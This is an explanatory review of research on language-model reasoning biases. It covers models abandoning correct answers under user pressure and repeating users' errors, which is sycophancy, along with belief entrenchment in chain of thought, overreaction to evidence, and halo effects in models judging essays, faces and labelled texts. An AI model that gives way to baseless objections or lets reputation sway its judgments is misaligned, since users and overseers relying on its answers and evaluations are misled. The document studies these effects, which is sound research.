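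The last experiment did produce escalation in a model working alone. o4-mini played a vice-president who had championed a failing division for over two decades, owned stock options tied to it, was getting divorced, and had a child's college fees to pay. It gave the division an average of 69% of a $50 million budget. The experiment had no version without these details, so it is impossible to know which of them mattered. The stock options alone could make the decision sensible for the character, even if not for the company. The experiment shows that a role can outweigh the financial evidence, but it doesn't show that the model was holding on to a decision it had made.

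### When models persist and when they give way

Gemma never changed its answer when that answer was in the transcript and nobody objected, and an agent working alone is usually in the same situation. If other models behave similarly, asking an agent to reconsider will do little unless someone also gives it new evidence or removes its first answer. An objection can easily cause too large a change, even when the objection is worthless.

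The content of the prompt seems to matter more than any general stubbornness. Gemma kept its answer more often when the prompt showed that answer, and the investment models kept theirs more often when the prompt included at least some argument on their side. Without that support, both usually gave way. The executive played by o4-mini could also see its earlier decision, but it received five years of results rather than a bare opinion, so moving the money was reasonable. A high rate of changed decisions indicates capitulation only if the objection didn't justify the change.

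In Pagadala and colleagues' tests, Nemotron lost about twice as much accuracy when a user insisted on a wrong answer as when the conversation contained a wrong answer from Nemotron itself. A model can also give up a correct answer without adopting the user's wrong one. In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026), a user's wrong belief led all three models to repeat the error in some cases, but in others it only turned a correct answer into an uncertain one.

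The evidence on ownership is less consistent. Kumaran and colleagues found that the effect of a visible answer depended on whose it was, while Xiao and Yu found no reliable difference between search notes described as the agent's own and notes described as a previous assistant's. Xiao and Yu's notes recorded an unfinished search, whereas Gemma, in the study by Kumaran and colleagues, had already given an answer, so ownership might matter only once a model has answered. The studies also used different models, which might also explain the difference.

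Newer models may also treat the source of a belief differently. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), a study of moral reasoning, compared how often eight models committed to a belief attributed to themselves, to the user or to another AI. None committed more often to the user's belief than to its own, which counts against a general tendency to put the user first. The older models committed more often to a belief presented as a memory than to one presented as an instruction, but this pattern largely reversed in the newer models. If this also holds for factual questions, an agent built on a newer model may be more likely to persist with a mistake in its instructions than with one in its memory.

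## Whether longer reasoning strengthens the belief it started from

In most of those tests, a model was given advice, arguments or results, and then kept or changed its answer. A model can also change its mind without any of these, by reasoning for longer before it answers. If its reasoning mostly collects arguments for the answer it already favours, it will become more confident for no good reason. Researchers can't tell from one transcript whether the extra confidence is deserved, so they look for a pattern across many questions. To do this, they need a standard for how an unbiased reasoner's beliefs would change.

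### The Bayesian standard

A reasoner who expects to become more confident, on average, should already be more confident. Suppose a forecaster gives a bill a 60% chance of passing, and a report due tomorrow will move her to either 80% or 40%. If she considers the two equally likely, her average belief tomorrow will be 60%, the same as today. If she thought a move to 80% was three times as likely as a move to 40%, the average would be 70%, and she should give the bill a 70% chance today.

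Statisticians call this the martingale property:

E[b_after − b_before | b_before = p] = 0, for every p

The average change in belief should be zero whether the starting belief is 20% or 80%, but rises and falls don't have to be equally common. An agent with 90% confidence in a claim might rise to 95% nine times out of ten and fall to 45% the other time, which still averages 90%. So an agent that keeps finding mild support for a strong belief isn't necessarily biased, as long as its confidence falls far enough when the support fails.

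The philosopher Kevin Dorst disputes this standard, arguing that it can be rational to predict the direction in which your own beliefs will change. He uses this to defend some political polarization as rational. The forum post *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization* defends the standard, which all the studies below use.

### The Martingale Score

To measure belief entrenchment, He and colleagues fit a straight line that predicts the change in belief from the starting belief. The slope of the line is the Martingale Score:

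M = Σ(Δbᵢ − mean Δb)(bᵢ − mean b) / Σ(bᵢ − mean b)²

Here bᵢ is the starting belief in case i and Δbᵢ is the change. For example, suppose a model reasons about four questions:

| Belief before | Belief after | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| 0.4 | 0.35 | −0.05 |
| 0.6 | 0.65 | +0.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | +0.10 |

The starting beliefs average 0.5 and the changes average zero. The numerator is 0.03 + 0.005 + 0.005 + 0.03 = 0.07 and the denominator is 0.09 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.20, so M is 0.35. This positive score indicates entrenchment, since low beliefs fell and high beliefs rose. A negative score would mean that low beliefs tended to rise relative to high ones. An unbiased reasoner should score about zero, but so would a model that raised every belief by 0.1, because a uniform shift doesn't affect the slope.

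He et al. tested six models on three kinds of question. The first kind came from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Polymarket and was about events that happened after the models' training data ended. The second came from r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post opinions and invite others to argue against them. For the third, the model acted as the area chair of a machine-learning conference and accepted or rejected a paper after reading its abstract and reviews.

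The models either reasoned step by step (chain of thought) or debated a copy of themselves that took the other side. They had no system prompt, one that encouraged critical thinking, or one with instructions to argue only for their existing belief. GPT-4o then read the reasoning and gave a probability for the point before the first step and for each step after that.

The table gives the scores for chain of thought without a system prompt. All of them are statistically significant except GPT-4o's for forecasting.

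| Model | Forecasting | r/ChangeMyView | Paper reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.002 | 0.067 | 0.073 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.021 | 0.050 | 0.068 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.034 | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.076 | 0.121 | 0.101 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.035 | 0.142 | 0.089 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.018 | 0.104 | 0.082 |

These scores are smaller than 0.35, but they measure entrenchment per reasoning step and can compound over many steps. Across the three prompts, chain of thought averaged 0.037 for forecasting and 0.103 for r/ChangeMyView. If these averages held for ten steps in a row, and a belief of 50% did not tend to move, a belief that started at 60% would end on average at about 64% in forecasting and 77% on r/ChangeMyView.

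Of the 54 chain-of-thought scores, 51 were positive. The three negative scores all came from paper reviews where the prompt told models to argue only for their existing belief, which was supposed to increase entrenchment. He et al. report an average of 0.086 for paper reviews, but the individual scores give that average only if we ignore the minus signs. With the signs included, the average is about 0.057.

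Debate had less consistent effects. None of the 18 forecasting scores under debate differed significantly from zero, and He et al. conclude that debate reduces entrenchment overall. In paper reviews, however, the debate scores averaged about 0.143, well above those for chain of thought. This comparison is rough because a debate turn may contain much more argument than one step of reasoning.

### What a positive score means

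A positive score doesn't prove that the reasoning was biased, because the score also depends on whether the starting beliefs were reasonable. For example, an underconfident model might give a 60% chance to events that happen 80% of the time and a 40% chance to events that happen 20% of the time. Good reasoning would raise the first estimate and lower the second, producing a positive score while making the model more accurate.

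Forecasting results from He and colleagues count against the explanation that reasoning only corrects overly cautious initial forecasts. If it did, we would expect setups with more entrenched beliefs, and so higher Martingale Scores, to be more accurate. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. With chain of thought, a Martingale Score of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly below 0.25, and a Martingale Score of 0.04 corresponded to one above it. This correlation remained when the researchers controlled for the model, the prompt and the other features of the setup, but it doesn't establish that entrenchment reduces accuracy.

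He and colleagues found no such link for paper reviews, perhaps because acceptance decisions are a noisy measure of the truth, and r/ChangeMyView has no correct answers to check against. The evidence that entrenchment does harm therefore comes only from the domain with the least entrenchment. Even there, averaged across the setups, beliefs moved slightly closer to the truth during reasoning, except when the prompt told models to argue for their existing belief.

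Another difficulty is that the judge, GPT-4o, is instructed to report its own belief, as an independent observer, after reading each step. The belief before the first step is therefore GPT-4o's opinion on the question, even when another model wrote the reasoning. A positive score means that the reasoning pushed a reader further in the direction the reader already leaned. This is worrying for people who rely on such reasoning, but the reader's belief may differ from the one the reasoning model would act on.

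### How the starting belief affects the reasoning and the answer

Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured the starting belief without a judge. They gave multiple-choice questions to three small open-weight models, Mistral-7B, Llama3-8B and OLMo2-7B, and recorded the probability that each model assigned to each option when it had to answer immediately. The strength of the belief depends on its entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread:

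H = −(1 / log n) × Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

The normalized entropy H is 0 if the model is certain of one option and 1 if it considers all n options equally likely. A model that gives one of five options a probability of 90% and the others 2.5% each has an H of about 0.29, which indicates a strong belief.

The researchers then looked for the belief's influence in two places. The first was the reasoning itself. When Mistral-7B started with a strong belief about an everyday-knowledge question, it wrote shorter reasoning, which explained the option it supported but said less about why the others were wrong. The reasoning was also more likely to support the model's immediate answer. (Four larger models voted on which option the reasoning supported.)

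This pattern resembles confirmation bias, but easy questions could also produce it. A model that knows the answer has good reason to be confident, write little and keep its answer. But Mistral-7B also tended to keep its answer when it was confident and wrong. Wan and colleagues don't calculate how far the reasoning should have changed the belief, so their correlations can't separate bias from justified confidence, which the Martingale Score attempts to do.

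The second place was the step from reasoning to answer, where the relevance and conclusiveness of the reasoning mattered less to Mistral-7B's final answer when its starting belief was strong. Wan and colleagues also had OLMo2-7B and Mistral-7B answer questions using each other's reasoning when that reasoning contradicted their own immediate answers. On the everyday-knowledge questions, OLMo2-7B followed Mistral-7B's reasoning in 50% of cases when its own belief was strong and 78% when it was weak. When the models swapped roles, the figures were 51% and 83%. Part of the gap is reasonable, since a model with a strong belief should require better reasoning to change its answer, but the researchers don't report how often the model would have been right to reject the reasoning.

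Wan and colleagues also suggest that confirmation bias explains why chain of thought helps more with mathematics than with everyday knowledge, since subjective questions leave more room for bias. The evidence is mixed. Reasoning raised Mistral-7B's accuracy by 12.6 points on mathematics and lowered it by 2.1 on everyday knowledge, as they predicted. But OLMo2-7B gained 14.3 points on everyday knowledge, supposedly the subject most vulnerable to the bias. They attribute this gain to OLMo2-7B's weaker starting beliefs, which is plausible, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the results.

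### Beliefs that move when experimental results arrive

*LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tracked models' beliefs as experimental results came in, and found that the models overreacted to the results rather than becoming entrenched in their earlier beliefs. This differs from longer reasoning alone, where a model has no new evidence to react to.

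In one task, a model searches for the conditions that give a chemical reaction its highest yield. It can combine 12 ligands (molecules that attach to the metal catalyst) with four bases, four solvents, three concentrations and three temperatures, which makes 1,728 combinations. In each of ten rounds, the model proposes five combinations, and the software looks up their real yields and adds them to the prompt. The other tasks involve proteins, peptides, solar-cell molecules and metal catalysts.

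Akke and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7 with three versions of the prompt. One names the chemicals, one replaces most of the names with labels such as "ligand_1" but keeps the chemicals' properties, and one disguises the task as a choice among things like cars and trees. The versions varied how much prior knowledge the models could use while keeping the results the same.

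A judge, GPT-5-mini, read the reasoning from each round and estimated the probability the model assigned to each option being in the best combination. For instance, the judge divided 100% among the 12 ligands. The researchers also estimated beliefs from the options the model chose to test. They left the metal-catalyst task out of this analysis because the model's beliefs in that task were too hard to measure.

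Besides the Martingale Score, they used a test from economics. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, showed that a Bayesian's beliefs should move, on average, exactly as much as the Bayesian's uncertainty falls. In Akke and colleagues' version, the excess movement is

Z = average movement − average fall in uncertainty

The movement in a round is the sum of the squared changes in belief over all the options, and the uncertainty is 1 − Σb², where b is the belief in each option. Suppose there are two ligands, each at 50%, and a result moves them to 80% and 20%. The movement is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. The uncertainty falls from 0.50 to 0.32, which is also 0.18, so there is no excess movement. If the next result moves both ligands back to 50%, the total movement is 0.36 but the uncertainty is back at 0.50. An unbiased reasoner will sometimes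 reverse like this, but one that does it too often must have reacted too strongly to earlier results.

Overreaction therefore makes Z positive and M negative, while entrenchment does the opposite. Akke and colleagues found a positive Z and a negative M in every round and with every version of the prompt. Beliefs moved about three times as far after the first results as in an average later round. Beliefs estimated from the models' choices showed the same pattern.

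### How noise can make a rational agent seem to overreact

A judge can misread a model's belief, and these errors bias both statistics towards overreaction. If the true belief is 60% but the judge reads it as 70%, an accurate reading in the next round will look like a fall of ten points, although the belief hasn't changed. A reading that is too low will similarly produce a false rise.

To see the effect on the slope, let q be the true belief, e the judge's error and b = q + e the measured belief. In the next round, these become q′, e′ and b′. The measured change is then

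b′ − b = (q′ − q) + e′ − e

The error e is part of the measured starting belief, but it enters the change with a minus sign. If errors average zero, have variance σ², and are unrelated to the true beliefs and to each other, then

naive slope = [Cov(q′ − q, q) − σ²] / [Var(q) + σ²]

The covariance is zero for an unbiased reasoner, so its score is −σ² / [Var(q) + σ²], which is negative. In the four-question example, the starting beliefs have a variance of 0.05. If the judge's errors had a standard deviation of 0.1, σ² would be 0.01 and an unbiased reasoner would score about −0.17. The entrenched model's score would fall from 0.35 to about 0.13.

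Akke and colleagues give the same formula in their methods section and tested it on a simulated Bayesian agent with random errors added to its beliefs. The formula predicted a slope of −0.040 and the simulation produced −0.035, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The errors also added 0.024 to the agent's excess movement, compared with the predicted 0.025.

Their correction uses the measured belief from one round earlier, b₋₁:

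corrected slope = Cov(b′ − b, b₋₁) / Cov(b, b₋₁)

The error in b₋₁ doesn't appear in b or b′, so it no longer creates a false link between the starting belief and the change. The corrected slope for the simulated agent was 0.002, indistinguishable from zero. For excess movement, the researchers estimate the noise from how often consecutive changes cancel out, then subtract it. Real overreaction also causes such reversals, so this correction tends to understate it.

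The slope correction assumes that the judge's errors are independent from round to round. But a judge might overrate the same well-known ligand several rounds in a row. If half of each error carried over to the next round, the correction would remove only half of the false covariance, and an unbiased agent would still appear to overreact. The simulation can't rule this out because its errors were independent by design. Akke and colleagues found that three different judges largely agreed, but judges can agree because they make the same mistakes.

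### Why the two studies disagree

This kind of noise can't explain the disagreement between the two sets of results. It lowers the Martingale Score, so correcting for it would raise He and colleagues' scores, which were already positive. Akke and colleagues did correct for it, and their scores remained negative.

Differences in the starting beliefs could explain part of it. An overconfident model can get a negative score by responding sensibly to evidence, just as an underconfident one can get a positive score by reasoning well. If a model gives a ligand a 60% chance of being best when such ligands turn out to be best only 30% of the time, its belief should fall on average as results come in. Akke and colleagues found that the stated beliefs were overconfident, although they couldn't tell whether the model or the judge was responsible. Overconfidence might account for much of the large first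 movement, but it explains the later rounds less well, because by then the data have had time to correct the starting belief.

The judge may also mistake a plan for a belief. A model that is exploring will discuss different ligands in different rounds, and a judge that interprets this as changing confidence will overstate how much the model's beliefs changed. Beliefs estimated from the model's choices have the same weakness, so the two measures may agree partly because they share this error. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) avoids a judge by using the model's own predicted probabilities, but companies don't usually provide access to these for their best models.

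The most obvious difference is that the task in He and colleagues' study gave models no new information as they reasoned, whereas the one in Akke and colleagues' study gave them results every round. A model may rely on its existing view when it has only its own arguments, and on the latest results when it receives them. Akke and colleagues also cite card-drawing experiments in which people overreacted to weak evidence and underreacted to strong evidence, and language models likewise overreacted to weak evidence. Yields for five of 1,728 combinations are fairly weak evidence about which is best.

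Models don't always overreact to new evidence. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that in long games with hidden information, models' belief updates became smaller and less Bayesian as the rounds went on, which could leave them with outdated hypotheses. *BayesBench* (Jiang and Efroni, 2026) gave seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters evidence over several turns. Larger models were better at inferring hidden quantities and occasionally matched the Bayesian answer, but this didn't reliably improve their predictions. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) also found that models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update on evidence in a prompt.

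The two studies also have no models in common, and Akke and colleagues' models are newer. In He and colleagues' study, DeepSeek R1, which learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning, was significantly less entrenched than the other models. This is a hint that training a model to reason can reduce entrenchment, much as thinking mode helped the Qwen3 models find hidden rules. But the evidence comes from only one model, and neither study directly tested whether length itself entrenches a belief by assigning longer reasoning to some runs and shorter reasoning to others.

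Overreaction on average also doesn't rule out entrenchment in particular cases. The best ligand in the reaction task, CgMe-PPh, is obscure, while X-Phos is far better known. When the prompt disguised the chemicals, CgMe-PPh made up 48.5% of GPT-5.4's ligand choices and X-Phos made up 12.3%. When the prompt named them, CgMe-PPh's share fell to 5.6% and X-Phos's rose to 63.3%. Qwen3.5 also neglected CgMe-PPh when the prompt named the chemicals, but the other three models didn't do so significantly.

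In a fifth of its runs with the real names, GPT-5.4 never mentioned CgMe-PPh. Here the prior belief hurt the search by affecting which experiments the model chose. A model that doesn't test a ligand gets no direct results that could correct its belief about that ligand, so it can miss the best answer even if it responds properly to every result it sees.

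## Halo effects in ratings and choices

In a halo effect, an opinion about one quality affects the judgment of another, as when an agent grading essays gives a higher score for accuracy because the prose is fluent. GPT-5.4's preference for X-Phos was different, because a ligand's reputation partly reflects how well it works and so was relevant to the task. Psychologists have studied halo effects in people for over a century, and much of what they learned about measuring them also applies to language models.

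### Officers, cadets and a Belgian lecturer

The psychologist Edward Thorndike found the halo effect in ratings that army officers gave their men. The officers scored each man separately on qualities such as physique, intelligence, leadership and character. Thorndike (1920) thought the correlations between these scores were "too high and too even". The early textbook *Procedures in employment psychology* gives his figures for one officer, who rated 137 aviation cadets. The officer's scores for intelligence correlated at 0.51 with those for physique, 0.58 with leadership and 0.64 with character. When eight officers rated the same men, general ability as an officer correlated at 0.67 on average with flying ability, which Thorndike considered a specialised skill. The officers seemed to have formed a general opinion of each man and let it influence every score.

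In *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) tested this kind of influence by showing 118 students a seven-minute interview with a psychology lecturer, a Belgian with a fairly strong French accent. Half saw him being warm and enthusiastic. The other half saw him being cold, for example explaining that he gave weekly quizzes because he couldn't trust students to do the reading. The students then rated his physical appearance, mannerisms and accent on a scale from "extremely appealing" to "extremely irritating".

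Most students who saw the warm version found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, and most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The first group split about equally on his accent, but the overwhelming majority of the second found it irritating.

The lecturer might have smiled more when he was being warm. To check, Nisbett and Wilson showed the interviews without sound to another 34 students, who rated his appearance and mannerisms almost the same in both versions. This check couldn't show whether he also softened his accent, so the result for accent is less certain than the one for appearance.

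The students didn't notice the effect. Most of those asked said their liking for the lecturer hadn't influenced their other ratings. Students who saw the cold version reported the reverse, that his accent, appearance and mannerisms had made them like him less. A model's written reasons for a score deserve similar caution, because they can omit what changed the score.

Their experiment suggests a simple way to measure a halo effect. If A and B are independent traits, the effect of A on the rating of B is

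H = (average rating of B when A is good) − (average rating of B when A is bad)

Everything relevant to B must stay the same, which is easier to ensure with a text than with a lecturer. Of the tests described earlier, the one by Malberg and colleagues fits this definition, but CogMir's test of whose advice to take does not.

Nisbett and Wilson also distinguish a weak form of the halo effect from a strong one. In the weak form, people fill in what they don't know, for instance by assuming that a good-looking stranger is also kind. In the strong form, they change their judgement of something they can assess, such as a face on a screen.

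### Why correlated ratings don't prove a halo

Thorndike's correlations could arise without a halo effect, because good qualities may really go together. Fitter cadets may also have been better leaders, for example. Nisbett and Wilson add that ratings can be correlated just because raters have different tastes. A football player might like hearty, muscular men while a drama student likes witty, slender ones. If hearty men tend to be muscular and witty men slender, both students will rate the men they like as better looking, even though neither judgement has influenced the other.

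A small calculation shows how completely the two explanations can overlap. Suppose traits A and B each have a variance of 1 and a true correlation of ρ. A rater judges A accurately, but for B reports B + hA, so h is the strength of the halo. The correlation between the two ratings is then

(ρ + h) / √(1 + h² + 2hρ)

A rater with no halo produces ratings with a correlation of 0.5 if the traits' true correlation is 0.5. A rater with an h of 0.58 produces the same correlation if the traits are unrelated. Only an experiment that changes A and leaves B alone can distinguish the two raters. Raising A by one point doesn't change the first rater's score for B, but raises the second rater's by 0.58.

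In *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error*, Murphy, Jako and Anhalt (1993) called for a moratorium on using halo measures as outcomes in applied research, because researchers had not managed to separate real correlations from illusory ones. In Murphy and Reynolds's experiment, *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?*, people watched sets of videotapes in which the real correlation between the qualities they were rating varied widely. Only extreme differences in that correlation reliably affected the correlation between their ratings, so correlated ratings are a poor guide to how closely the qualities themselves are related.

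An overall impression can also be useful evidence, depending on what the agent is rating and what else it can see. If an agent can't check whether a researcher collected data honestly, the researcher's record is relevant. The record is much less relevant to whether the researcher's paper is clearly written, which the agent can judge by reading it. Goffin, Jelley and Wagner (2003) note in *Is halo helpful?* that psychologists have argued that halo could be beneficial in some situations.

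### Attractive faces and famous backers

The classic human example of a halo is physical attractiveness, and *Beauty and the Bias* (2025) tested for it in multimodal models, which accept images as well as text. The models saw ordinary and digitally beautified faces and chose between a positive trait and its opposite, such as "trustworthy" and "untrustworthy". On average across the models, beautification had a statistically significant effect in 92.6% of these scenarios. It moved the choices towards the positive trait, with a handful of exceptions in two models.

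This is quite good evidence of a halo effect, because a beauty filter doesn't make anyone more trustworthy. But it is the weak form, because a photograph contains almost no information about trustworthiness and the model has to guess. The 92.6% is the share of scenarios with a detectable effect, not the size of the effect.

A famous name might have the same effect as an attractive face. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) gave a language model descriptions of two business models and asked which was more likely to succeed from an investor's point of view. They then added one sentence saying that the technology investor Peter Thiel, the entrepreneur Elon Musk or Saeid Kazemi backed "this model". Kazemi is one of the paper's authors and presumably unknown to the language model. The researchers collected 20 answers for each name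 and compared the probabilities behind them.

Thiel's name increased support for the endorsed business by 12.7 percentage points more than Kazemi's did, and Musk's by 13.2 points more. Camuffo and colleagues call this a halo effect because an endorser's fame has nothing to do with the quality of a business model.

That is doubtful for the question they asked. A business backed by Thiel is probably more likely to succeed than one backed by an unknown person, both because he may have examined it carefully and because he can bring money and contacts. An unbiased investor would take this into account. Elsewhere in the paper, Camuffo and colleagues ask which of the two descriptions is better written. That question would be a much better halo test, because an investor's backing doesn't change how well a description is written.

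Kazemi differs from Thiel and Musk in more than fame, and a model might respond to the nationality it infers from his name. Testing several unknown names would help rule this out. All three groups had a backer, so the 13-point difference measures the advantage of a famous backer over an unknown one, not the effect of having a backer at all.

The 20 answers for each name all concern the same pair of businesses, so they give a fairly precise result for that pair but don't show how the effect varies across others. The effect may also vary across models. When Camuffo and colleagues had six models compare the businesses in a separate test, Gemini 2.0 Flash chose A every time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose B 85% of the time. Rearranging the clauses of the question without changing its meaning moved the answers by 8 to 28 points compared with other wordings, so a 13-point shift is not unusual for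 this task. Prestige seems to have influenced the choice, and some of that influence may have been reasonable.

### The author's name on a text

An author's name is less relevant when the judge can read the whole text. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each write a blog post of about 200 words on each of ten titles. The three models then judged all 30 posts with no author labels, with the true labels, and with two sets of false labels that attributed each post to each of the other two models in turn.

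The judges picked the best post for each title and rated every post for coherence, informativeness and conciseness. The next table shows how often each model picked its own posts as the best. Only the labels on the posts differ between columns.

| Judge | No label (%) | True label (%) | False label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.0 | 44.7 | 25.8 as "Gemini" |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.3 | 11.3 | 51.4 as "Claude" |
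| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.7 | 60.0 | 54.2 as "ChatGPT", 18.5 as "Gemini" |

Gemini picked its own posts nearly half the time when their author wasn't identified, about a ninth of the time when they were correctly attributed to Gemini, and slightly more than half the time when they were attributed to Claude.

In Saraf and colleagues' table for the first set of false labels, Gemini gave most of its votes to posts labelled "Claude", and Claude gave most of its votes to posts labelled "ChatGPT". This contradicts their statement that the judges consistently favoured the posts they believed to be their own under those labels. The models seem to have had something closer to a brand preference, in which the name "Gemini" hurt a post with every judge and the name "Claude" usually helped.

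That preference had some basis. Even without labels, the other two judges picked Gemini's posts only 7% to 12% of the time, and Claude's posts got the highest ratings for coherence. So a judge that expected less of Gemini would often have been right about these posts. But the judge could read the posts, and should have hardly needed the label to decide whether 200 words were coherent.

The label moved votes by up to 50 points, but ratings by no more than 12. The ratings are a better measure of the halo effect, because votes exaggerate small changes in the models' opinions when the candidates are close. Suppose a judge gives three posts 85, 84 and 83 out of 100. A label that adds two points to the second post makes it the winner, and if this happens for every title, the post's share of the votes goes from 0% to 100%.

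Informativeness ratings changed the most, while conciseness ratings stayed largely the same. We would expect this if reputation has more influence on vaguer qualities, because a model can judge whether a short post is concise without much interpretation. The changes in informativeness are the experiment's best evidence of a halo effect, specifically the strong form, since the judge could read everything it was rating. However, the experiment used only ten titles and Saraf and colleagues report no significance tests, so small differences between the models or the three qualities may be due to chance.

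Peer review can have the same problem when reviewers know who wrote a paper. Saraf and colleagues' design would be easy to adapt, because an experimenter could give a reviewing agent the same manuscript with different author names and compare its scores for clarity, method and originality. Their blog posts don't show what would happen. A manuscript takes more work to assess than 200 words of prose, so a reviewing agent might rely more on the names.

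### Several scores in one response

A halo effect can arise without a famous name or any other outside information. When a model scores several qualities of a text in one response, the scores it has already written are part of its input for the next one and can influence it.

In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) had GPT-4 score summaries of news articles first for coherence (how well the sentences work together) and then for consistency (whether the summary agrees with the facts in the article). A summary can easily have one quality without the other, yet GPT-4's scores for the two had a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human experts.

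GPT-4 had in effect given each summary nearly the same score twice. The comparison with the experts somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the experts rated most summaries as highly consistent, and a correlation tends to be low when one of the scores hardly varies. But the true correlation between coherence and factual accuracy is unlikely to be as high as 0.979.

Stureborg and colleagues call this anchoring. In a second test, with GPT-3.5 Turbo, they changed the position of coherence in the list. The rank correlation between its coherence scores and the experts' was highest when coherence came first, at 0.400. It was 0.391 in second place, 0.359 in third and 0.368 in fourth. This fits the idea that earlier scores interfere with later ones, but the decline is small.

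The correlation could be high because GPT-4 copied the first number (anchoring), because it formed a general opinion of the summary and used it for every score (a halo effect), or because it could not tell the two qualities apart. An experimenter could separate anchoring from the other two by writing a false first score into the response, such as a 3 instead of an 8, and having the model continue. The summary would be the same, so any change in the second score would be due to the false number.

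A much larger study of models newer than GPT-4 had less alarming results. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models from four companies score 977 practice essays for a Brazilian school examination and up to 1,400 essays in English. The models included several versions of Claude Sonnet and Opus, up to 4.6. He registered his hypotheses and methods before collecting the data, which makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards.

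Because good writers tend to be good at many things, Sunkavalli first predicted every score from the essay's overall quality, the judge's severity and the difficulty of the skill being scored. He then compared the actual scores with the predictions. If a judge tends to score the same essays higher than predicted for both grammar and argument, a general impression has probably affected both scores.

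Sunkavalli concludes that there is no credible evidence that the models show a stronger halo effect than trained human raters, and he treats the question as open. In the comparison he had planned, the models' halo was at or above the human range, but the models had scored Brazilian essays and the humans English ones. When he compared them on the same two sets of English essays, no model had a stronger halo than the more halo-prone of the two human raters.

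Scoring each skill in a separate call cut the halo by half, so that half came from producing the scores together, as Stureborg and colleagues suspected. The other half might come from an impression the model forms again each time it reads the essay, or from overlap between skills that the predictions missed. Sunkavalli's method rules out more alternative explanations than a plain correlation does, but it doesn't change one quality of an essay while holding the others fixed.

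Differences in severity between models were a far bigger problem than halo. The harshest and most lenient models were 219 points apart on the Brazilian scale, which runs from 0 to 1,000.

Other work on scoring also gives mixed results. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) found that models gave similar scores across several qualities even when some were objectively weaker, especially in creative writing. It calls this "criteria entanglement" and notes that overlap between the criteria explains some of it. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, had GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash judge texts either one criterion at a time or all at once. Their main conclusions were the same either way, but these concerned whether cheaper classifiers could replace the models, not how one score affects another. They also found that on graded scales the models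 agreed with one another more than with human raters, so agreement among models is weak evidence that a score is not inflated.

Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, came closer to a controlled test of grading, using a scoring system built partly on language models. The system scores short written answers about how to behave in a given situation. Spelling and elegance should not matter in these answers, and the scores were generally robust to both, as well as to meaningless padding. Repeating long passages lowered the scores on average. So halo effects from good writing aren't inevitable, at least in a system designed to score only what is relevant.

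### From a rating to a decision

A halo effect that looks small on each criterion can matter when an agent adds up the scores. Suppose a hiring agent scores applicants from 0 to 10 on communication and four technical skills, and invites those with the highest totals to interview. A better covering letter raises an applicant's communication score from 6 to 8, which is fair. If it also raises each of the four technical scores by half a point, the applicant's total goes up by four points instead of two. The letter then counts twice as much as the employer intended, and nobody could tell this from reading the technical scores.

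The evidence for such consequences is indirect, because most of these experiments end once a model has read a text or looked at a face and given a score or made a choice. An agent would then act on its rating, for example by opening one applicant's portfolio and skipping another's. Further reading might correct a false impression, as research did for some of the planted conclusions in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, or the impression might determine what the agent reads. Camuffo and colleagues advise against using language models to score people for hiring or performance reviews, except as advice under strict human oversight.

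*Artificial Impressions* (2025) hints that impressions can affect what a model does as well as how it rates. The researchers estimated how warm and how competent the writer of a prompt seemed to three small models, then compared these estimates with the quality of the models' replies in real conversations. Warmer impressions went with better replies in all three models. The relationship was strongest in Llama 3.2 1B, where the odds of a higher quality score were almost three times as high at the highest possible warmth estimate as at the lowest. The models also hedged more when the writer seemed less competent.

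The researchers controlled for prompt length, so it doesn't explain these results. However, they observed real conversations and didn't vary the impressions experimentally. Friendly, competent writers may ask clearer questions, which are easier to answer well. To test for a halo effect, an experimenter would have to ask the model the same question in a warm message and a cold one, keep the instructions equally clear, and compare the quality of the replies.

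## Agents that judge work after being told a verdict

A model can score an essay by reading it, but judging an agent's work often requires information that the judge isn't shown. If an agent reports that it copied 200 customer records into a database, the report can look fine even if the records are wrong, so the judge has to query the database. People can do this, but agents now produce more work than people have time to check, and some of it takes an expert to understand. Developers therefore increasingly use another agent as the judge.

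### Why developers give judges tools

A text-only judge has to rely on what is in its prompt. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains that the prompt may leave out the state of the files, the result of running the code, or a fact that the model never learned. A judge with tools can check these before it decides.

Zhuge and colleagues introduced the idea with a judge for 55 software-development tasks. According to *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025), the judge examined the agent's steps as well as the result and scored each requirement separately. *A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents* (2025) adds that this judge agreed with human experts more closely than a text-only judge did, and was faster and cheaper than manual review.

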